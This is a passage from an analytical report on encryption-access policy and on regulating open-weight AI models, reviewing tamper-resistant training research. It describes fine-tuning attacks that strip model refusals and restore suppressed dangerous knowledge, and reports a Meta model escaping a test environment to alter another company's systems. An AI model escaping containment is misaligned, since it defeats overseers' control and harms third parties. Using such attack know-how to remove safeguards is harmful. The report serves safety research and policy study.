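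Congress passed no law favoring either side. In 1997 and 1998 members introduced seven bills on encryption, and the only one to pass either chamber dealt mainly with computer security at NIST. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act began as a bill to loosen export controls, but two House committees rewrote it to keep or tighten those controls. A new version in 1999 had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees approved five conflicting texts, and the bill went no further.

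The National Research Council's study, which Congress had requested, advised the government to experiment with escrow but not to promote it aggressively, and to relax export controls gradually. The study did not end the deadlock.

In an earlier study, Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) concluded that the White House withdrew Clipper because it knew Congress would otherwise pass SAFE. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave Congress much less weight. But the deadlock meant that the administration could not make escrow compulsory, so it had to persuade companies to adopt it, and any large company could refuse.

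### What eleven participants remembered

Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people between October 2020 and March 2021, choosing them from documents and other participants' suggestions. Eleven agreed to an interview, including four former officials, two from the NSA, and people from industry and digital rights groups. The researchers asked everyone the same questions by video and let them expand on their answers.

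Most of the eleven considered industry's objections important, and McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". This testimony counts for a good deal, because McConnell worked at the centre of the policy from 1993 to 1997. Denning also thought that industry had perhaps the largest role. Four others departed from the study's conclusion to different degrees:

- Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, did not see industry as a big influence. George called the court rulings the main driver, together with public anger about privacy.
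- Rotenberg thought the court decisions influential, along with the OECD guidelines and the National Research Council's study.
- Baker credited the combination of technology companies and privacy groups, and doubted that the privacy groups could have won alone.
- William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, did not believe in a single cause but agreed that escrow could not work if the companies opposed it.

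Jarvis and Martin question whether George's post at the NSA gave him a good view of industry's lobbying. The same doubt applies to other interviewees in the small sample. Baker left the NSA in 1994, before the administration introduced key recovery. Bidzos, who described the lobbying as decisive, had helped to organise it. The study includes neither Gore nor anyone from Microsoft, which dominated that lobbying. The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and the researchers acknowledge that secrecy laws or concern for reputation may have shaped the answers.

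The study is more convincing about which arguments officials listened to than about whether those arguments were correct. The disagreement over whether industry or foreign opposition defeated key escrow may also be partly about labels. Industry's case relied on the supply of foreign products, and the lack of international agreement made that case much harder to rebut.

None of the eleven named Blaze's forgery as decisive, and the government was still promoting escrow three years after its publication.

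### Whether the feared harm arrived

Officials had warned that strong encryption without escrow would make wiretaps useless. For more than a decade, official figures showed little sign of this. Blaze noted in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had not stopped them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Blaze argued that this was because investigators could usually find a readable copy, or the key, on a computer.

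The Mercatus Center at George Mason University (2016) added up the reports for 2001 to 2014. Later figures, from JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping* for 2020 and U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, look very different.

| Period | Wiretaps | Met encryption | Officials could not decrypt | Undecrypted share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
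| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The 2025 share may be too low because prosecutors had not yet filed reports on 329 of the wiretaps. For 2024, U.S. Courts recorded 533 wiretaps that officials could not decrypt.

The FBI has long said that such statistics understate the problem. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes the Bureau's Amy Hess, who said that agents do not pursue a wiretap if they expect the suspect to use encryption. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, as one would expect if Hess is right. But at least the latest drop has other explanations, including a backlog of drug cases that the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared the year before.

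An investigation can also succeed without a readable wiretap, and the reports do not show how many cases failed because investigators could not read the messages. The harm that officials predicted in 1993 was negligible in the statistics for about twenty years and is now substantial, but its effect on crime is unknown. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right and that the consequences were only beginning to appear.

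### The wiretap law that carriers carried out

While Clipper was struggling, Congress passed a different access mandate, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Telephone networks were becoming digital, so investigators could no longer rely on attaching a device to a suspect's line. CALEA required telephone carriers to make sure their equipment allowed interception. Carriers also had to decrypt calls they had encrypted themselves, but not calls their customers had encrypted.

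The carriers built the interception function into switches that they owned and continued to run after the law took effect. The government could therefore hold identifiable companies responsible, and customers could not remove the function. Clipper, by contrast, had depended on a device that the customer held.

The carriers' control made the law enforceable but did not make the access safe. *加拿大 C-22 法案的參議院委員會審查與加密弱點的爭論* (2026), a Chinese-language news review on the site anoni.net, summarises a submission to Canadian legislators by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. According to that summary, the NSA found security flaws in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, later broke into American interception systems. These systems hold no escrowed keys, but Abelson and colleagues had predicted this kind of harm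 from access built for the police.

Governments still seek access, and their latest demands also fall on companies that run a service. On 3 December 2026 Canada's Senate passed Bill C-22, which would let the government require providers to build technical capabilities for investigators, and returned it to the House of Commons. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that senators first rejected, by 49 to 13, an amendment to stop the government using that part of the bill to make providers weaken encryption. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), the government says that the bill requires no back doors and that providers may decline a demand that would create a systemic vulnerability. In Britain, a tribunal confirmed in November that the government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud data. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed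 iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the government narrowed its demand to British users after a dispute with Washington. Apple brought a new challenge in July. The tribunal's judges expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 and have not yet ruled on whether the order is lawful (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Apple had already withdrawn the feature that kept the keys solely on users' own devices from British customers in February 2025. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, considers this compliance in effect. Apple could withdraw the feature from a whole country because it still ran the service.

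## What do laws and bills require of models whose weights are public?

As of December 2026, no statute in force in the United States or the European Union expressly requires that an open-weight model still refuse harmful requests, or still lack dangerous knowledge, after someone modifies it. Most rules concern what a developer does before release. The few that cover what happens afterwards are voluntary, never became law, or mainly concern marks on AI-generated content.

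The access laws that outlasted Clipper applied to companies that still ran the equipment. When a model's weights are public, lawmakers can regulate only the developer before release, the websites that host the files, or the people who modify them. A duty to test before release is fairly easy to enforce, because an identifiable company either ran the tests or did not. A duty of persistence, which requires some property of the model to survive what holders do to it, is harder to enforce because the developer's compliance depends on what strangers do.

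| Rule | Status | Who must do what | Are published weights covered? | Who answers after a stranger modifies the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | In force; hosting duty starts January 2027 | Producers of generative systems must put hidden marks in images, video and audio | Yes | An identifiable licensee, after a notice |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Law | Providers of generative systems must mark their output | Yes, including open-source systems | Probably whoever supplies the modified system |
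| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, with a voluntary code | Developers must document models, and reduce risk for the most capable | Yes, with exemptions | The modifier, but only after very large changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers must meet federal safety standards | Apparently | The developer, for some unintended actions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers must undergo independent evaluation | Apparently | Unclear |
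| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers need approval before release | Apparently | Unclear |
| White House review | Voluntary | Developers submit models to the government | Apparently not | Nobody |

### California's rules on hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, a provider must embed a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. This hidden, machine-readable information gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking whether content came from its system, but neither duty covers text.

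The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. A blog post from August, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, gives the example of someone who uploads a fine-tuned image model to a public site.

The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. None of the other statutes requires so clearly that a mark persist, although this one makes a general exception for what is technically infeasible. The blog post argues that no mark can meet this standard in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon. If so, either the exception frees open-weight developers from the requirement entirely or they cannot lawfully publish their models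 in California.

The choice is probably less stark. The Act requires the disclosure in a finished image to resist removal, which is different from requiring the model to keep its ability to mark images. If an unmodified model put a durable mark in every image, its developer could plausibly comply even though anyone with the weights could switch off marking for future images. Some current watermarks may not be durable enough even for that. In a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, acknowledged that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attack or ordinary changes such as file compression.

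For modified models, the Act relies on duties to act. The original version, in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. A provider who learned that a licensee had removed it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer cannot revoke them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, circulated a letter accusing the companies of deliberately misreading those licences to oppose a law they disliked.

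The enacted text replaced compulsory revocation with a process that has three steps:

1. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system out of compliance has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
2. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, including any copies, and must report which it did.
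3. If the licensee does not report, or reports having done neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

A developer with an irrevocable licence can therefore comply by sending a notice. The Act does not require providers to monitor or investigate licensees, so someone who downloads the weights anonymously and removes the marking will never receive one. The blog post called the licensing clause in an earlier draft "close to a no-op" for openly licensed weights.

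The duty on hosting sites may have more effect. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 California amendment bars any site that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download from knowingly making available a system that does not place the required disclosures. The definition of a hosting site has no minimum size, so it covers a university's mirror as well as Hugging Face, the largest library of open models. SB 1000 expanded the range of models that sites have to consider from those of a handful of very large providers to almost any image, video or audio model that someone uploads.

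Enforcing the law against a hosting site is more practical than enforcing it against someone who holds a copy of the weights, because the site is identifiable and controls what it serves. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. But the law covers only sites that act "knowingly", and a site that never tests uploaded models may not know what they do. The blog post predicts that sites' lawyers will prefer blanket filters, or a promise from each uploader, to testing models one by one.

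### Marking and modification under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties but not from this one. In December 2025, the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code on marking. The draft asked developers of open-weight models to build the marking into the weights during training. Companies that built products on the model would then inherit the marking, though anyone with the weights could still try to remove it with further training.

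The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows how these apply to open releases:

- Transparency commitments do not apply to models under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk".
- Copyright commitments apply to every general-purpose model.
- Safety and security commitments apply only to models with systemic risk.

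The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of the most capable open-weight models therefore lose the exemption and have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

The final code, from July 2025, comes closer than any statute to requiring lasting refusals. Under its safety chapter, signatories are meant to use mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they distribute the model. Neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, although following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The word "sufficiently" also leaves open how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

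The Act does not say who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else has modified it. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains for companies that adapt models. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations, which only a few companies could afford.

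Under this threshold, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes does not have to meet a frontier developer's obligations. Neither does someone who removes the model's refusals, which takes far less computing. The guidelines base the threshold on how much computing a modification uses, but the danger depends on what the modification does.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who tests a model and what happens if it fails.

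The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. The June draft that preceded the bill defined a "frontier developer" partly by gross revenue of more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue test like this would cover a large company whether or not it published its weights, but not an individual who later modified them.

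Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would test the models. Approval before release loses less of its effectiveness on open-weight models than other forms of control do, because it applies while the developer still has the only copy of the weights.

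The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Jacobs describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

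The draft's main provisions, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, do not ban publishing weights, but it is disputed whether the draft would end open release in practice. One argument that it would is that the developer of an open-weight model would remain exposed to claims about copies it cannot find or correct. The safety standards could also block release. If evaluators tested a model with its refusals removed, as anyone holding the weights could run it, a capable model might fail even though it would pass when offered through a monitored service. And since an emergency order could not recall existing copies, a cautious regulator would have reason to refuse permission at the start.

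But a model that lacks dangerous abilities could pass even after someone had stripped its refusals, and most open-weight models are well behind the frontier models that the draft targets. Liability for "unintended actions" also fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits a person who deliberately misuses a modified model. The text can still change, since Beyer has invited further comments. The disagreement is over whether liability still applies after a stranger has changed the model, and whether evaluators test the model as released or as someone with the weights could modify it. Under the stricter answer to both questions, the draft would probably stop open release of the most capable models but not of weaker ones.

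California's 2024 bill *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Derivatives could include versions fine-tuned by other people, which made the bill the closest American legislation had come to a persistence duty for dangerous abilities. The magazine Reason objected that the bill made developers liable for other people's harmful modifications without telling them which safeguards would be enough, and that they would therefore keep their models closed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

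SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, avoided the problem by focusing on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that one interim version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but, unlike SB 1047, would not have required them to keep that ability.

### The White House review

The Trump administration runs its own safety review, which is formally voluntary. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little was known about the review except that it apparently excluded both American and Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. They had been resisting proposals to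 restrict Chinese open models, and won an exemption from review as well.

Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, so the exemption would apparently have taken that model out of the review. MacCarthy sees no reason why deciding to publish should excuse a developer from checking whether the model might do the same thing.

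Defenders of the exemption reply that a review would be pointless, because anyone can remove the approved safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model stripped of its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy counters that people can also remove safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. This is true, but the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and close the account.

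A better reply is that the objection applies only to deliberate misuse. An agent that leaves its test environment can harm others even when its user doesn't want to remove any safeguards, and a review can check for that. Reviewers could also remove a model's refusals and test what it would then do for a hostile user. A pre-release review can therefore be useful even if no safeguard lasts, provided that the government is prepared to block a model that fails. MacCarthy accepts this condition and argues that a ban could extend to hosting sites and cloud companies, which raises separate enforcement questions.

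### What developers and think tanks propose

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights and asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's own statement that July opposed a ban, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, praised only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. That condition would make the right to publish a model's weights depend on what the model can do.

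Mike Masnick of the technology news site Techdirt was not persuaded. In a headline, he accused Anthropic of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", and he pointed out that the company has never released an open-weight model. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, since free models compete with the access it sells. That is a reason to examine its conditions closely, but it does not settle whether a dangerous model should be published.

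In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. The draft would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. A slow procedure is a bigger drawback for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a court order may come after the weights are public. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrode state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

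The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet conditions that the law sets in advance. The think tank presents the plan as a response to Chinese laboratories, whose models have become the default choice for developers who want models they can download and modify. The safe harbour would remove the uncertainty that Reason complained of in SB 1047, but its effect on safety would depend on the conditions. If a developer could qualify by testing and documenting the model it released, only the person who modified that model would be liable for the modified version, and that person might never be found.

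Dean Ball, a policy writer, assigns responsibility in a similar way in a draft statute that treats whoever fine-tunes the weights as the developer of the resulting model. This is fair to the original developer and works for companies that adapt models openly.

Özcan and colleagues instead propose that developers release models in tiers, and fully open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Developers would have to show that safeguards persist before publishing the weights, which avoids having to pursue unknown users afterwards. This would require evidence of how well the safeguards hold up against people who have the weights and are determined to remove them.

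### An age signal in software that anyone can change

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty outside AI. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to pass an age range to applications. This requirement suits centrally maintained systems like Apple's and Microsoft's much better than Linux. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts, and any user can edit the code.

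Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how open-source groups took these objections to legislators, who wrote a revision, AB 1856. Its definition of "operating system provider" excludes anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that, in general, a legal duty should match what a person knows and controls. California's notice procedure for AI licensees follows the same principle.

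The exemption does little to weaken age signals, because most children use a phone or computer whose maker still has to comply. An equally broad exemption for open-weight models would cover exactly the copies whose safeguards users can remove.

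## Can a model be trained so that fine-tuning does not remove its refusals?

Training can make a model's refusals harder to remove, but nobody has yet shown that it can stop fine-tuning from removing them. In most independent tests, training a defended model for longer or changing a few ordinary settings restored the behaviour or knowledge that the defence was meant to suppress. Some defences also made the models noticeably worse at harmless tasks. These results matter for rules such as the European code of practice, which asks for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against fine-tuning attacks.

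### Why ordinary refusals come off easily

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs the model on a small batch of examples and calculates a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired text. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. A developer uses this procedure to make refusals more likely, and someone who holds the weights can use it to make them less likely.

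Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals with very little training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on ten harmful examples made a model give harmful responses. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, removed a small model's refusals in ten training steps. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, took between 40 and 293 steps, depending on the learning rate.

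Ten examples cannot teach a model how to answer thousands of other harmful requests. The model must already have had most of the ability to answer them, and the examples changed only which response it was most likely to give.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence that the ability remains. RepNoise is a defence that is meant to remove harmful information from a model by pushing its internal signals about harmful content towards random noise. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, a model defended this way largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. Training on unrelated material should not have restored that ability if the information had been removed.

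### How tamper-resistant training works

A developer can simulate fine-tuning attacks before release and adjust the weights until the attacks work poorly. The best-known method of this kind is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) designed it to resist an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for around 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude anyone with a significant fraction of the computing power used for the original training, because that person could build a model without safeguards. They also exclude attacks that use only prompts.

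The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It doesn't have to resist tampering yet. The second phase repeats the following cycle:

1. Make a copy of the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would have made the safeguard work better after the attack.
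4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a change that preserves its general ability. This is the outer update.
5. Discard the copy and start again.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 100 cycles to protect refusals and 750 to protect a model from which they had tried to remove dangerous knowledge.

In symbols, θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. TAR looks for the θ that minimises

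λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the attack has defeated the safeguard, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain is high if the model has lost general ability. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two goals. The first term has to be measured on the attacked copy, because fine-tuning can remove all the refusals a model had at release.

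The second loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

Here x is a piece of harmless text and L_LM measures how badly the model predicts it. The other part is a penalty that grows as the model's internal signals for that text, h_θ(x), drift from the signals it produced before the cycles began, h₀(x).

TAR approximates the outer update by treating the attack as a fixed displacement δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + δ. It calculates which change would reduce the loss at θ + δ and applies that change to θ. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR also measures the loss at various points during each simulated attack, so one attack also serves as several shorter ones.

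How well the method works depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, they rewarded high entropy, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all the words it could produce next. An older method tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested that approach, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell back, so an attacker could succeed by continuing. With the entropy loss, the attack eventually failed along all 64 steps.

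### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks meant to recover restricted knowledge and five meant to remove refusals. Most of the knowledge attacks lasted 500 steps, far longer than the attacks simulated during training.

| What the model should withhold | Without TAR, after attack | With TAR, after attack | General ability without TAR | General ability with TAR |
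|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security knowledge | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The first three rows give average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. General ability in those rows is accuracy in other exam subjects. The last row gives the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded, and its general ability figure is a conversation score out of ten.

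TAR was much better at preventing the recovery of suppressed knowledge than at preserving refusals. After an attack, nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts still succeeded, compared with just under three-quarters for a model with ordinary refusal training. This improvement came with a clear loss of conversational quality. Qi and colleagues called the reported benefit for refusals marginal and examined only the knowledge version, so the early debate about TAR is more informative about suppressed knowledge than about refusals.

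The averages also hide failures. In the biosecurity tests, six of the 26 attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. A holder who is free to try several attacks will keep the best result, so that result matters more than the average.

Tamirisa and colleagues showed that a developer can fix a weakness once they know about it. An early version of their method failed against attacks that began with harmless data before moving to dangerous data. After they added such attacks to the simulations, the model's accuracy after these attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This helps a developer who finds the weakness before release, but it does not fix copies that people have already downloaded.

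TAR also passed one test of ordinary use. Fine-tuning the model on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics by five percentage points, and its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### What happened when other researchers tested TAR

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, and up to 5,000 in some tests. In December 2024 Qi and colleagues, using the weights and code that TAR's designers had published, reported that small variations in the same attacks could defeat the defence.

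They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had partly succeeded, with about 45% accuracy. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. Using a common, well-maintained training program instead of the designers' own made the attacks more reliable.

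Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR sometimes worked. The attacks that failed had become numerically unstable in their first few steps, which seemed to damage the model. When fine-tuning stayed stable, the knowledge came back. It also largely came back after fine-tuning on the biology material that TAR was supposed to leave intact, which should not have taught the model anything it had lost. TAR had apparently made the knowledge harder to recover without removing it.

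Part of the discrepancy came from a software fault. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a standard data-loading tool had overridden their random settings, so their test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. They corrected this, averaged each result over three runs and reduced the resistance they claimed from thousands of steps to hundreds. In the corrected tests, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied at 1,000. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so the two sets of results are partly compatible.

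Later tests cast doubt on the smaller claim too. Rosati and colleagues applied TAR to the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps an attacker needed to pass 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. At the lowest of five learning rates, TAR held for the full 510 steps of the test. At the other four, it failed after an average of 66 to 126 steps, which was several times longer than the 10 to 30 steps for the undefended model but still short. Every earlier defence in the comparison that relied on training the finished model failed at some learning rate.

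*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence, cites further evaluations in which attacks broke TAR without destroying the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues had observed that models which resisted an attack on their knowledge usually had poor general ability afterwards, so the attacker gained nothing.

### Why defences erode under continued training

The tests of TAR did not show whether it was just an imperfect early attempt. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) argued that the weakness was more general. It surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found that all relied on one or more of four ideas.

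| What the developer trains for | What this assumes about the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals survive small disturbances to the weights or internal signals | The attack changes the model no more than the disturbances did | Vaccine, VAA |
| Internal signals about harmful content turn into noise | The attack depends on signals present at release | RepNoise |
| The model still refuses, or stops working, after a simulated attack | The attack resembles the simulation in length and kind | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
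| Learning harmful answers damages general ability | The attacker cannot separate the two | SDD, SEAM |

Vaccine and VAA are the simplest examples of the problem. Their developers choose a set Δ of disturbances to the model's original weights θ, and minimise the worst loss at θ + δ for δ in Δ. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights a little further from θ, so an attacker who continues for long enough will push the disturbance outside Δ, where the developer has done nothing to protect refusals. The other defences have similar limits, because anyone who holds public weights can use them under conditions that the developer did not train for.

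To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They attacked every combination at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability with 600 questions and harmfulness with 1,000 prompts. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the harmful request.

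In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. At the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to the final harmfulness of Llama-3.1. Its six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version scored 0.528.

Other runs were less one-sided:

- With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate while general ability improved, which is the result an attacker would want.
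- With CTRAP on the model Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at that rate, but general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The attacker paid something for success.
- With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. This attack left a poor model.
- With VAA on Zephyr, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But this model was much weaker than the undefended Zephyr at release, with a general ability of 0.425 against 0.664.

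The study used one collection of harmful examples and one random ordering per run, and it did not include TAR or RepNoise. It also cannot show that VAA on Zephyr would withstand a longer attack. But the test was lenient towards the defences in one respect, because it varied only how long the attacker trained and did not adapt the attack to any particular defence, as a determined holder of the weights could.

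*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares defences that all refused every harmful prompt before an attack. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, Booster still refused 50% of the harmful prompts and a hybrid of two methods refused 20%. But the hybrid's responses contained the least harmful material according to an automated content filter, so the ranking depends on whether the tester counts refusals or judges what the model wrote. Testing the models only at release would not have revealed these differences, so newer benchmarks such as *TamperTest* test the model throughout the attack.

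### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because the simulated attacks are too short, longer attacks might help. They would be difficult to use with TAR, which already needs a lot of computation because it runs a new attack for every outer update. Its 750 cycles for dangerous knowledge required 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs a long simulated attack, records the total displacement δ and reuses it for many defensive steps before calculating a new one. At each defensive step, the training program reduces

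α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe responses and α sets the balance between the attacked model and the released one. The program can also run the attack and the defence in parallel.

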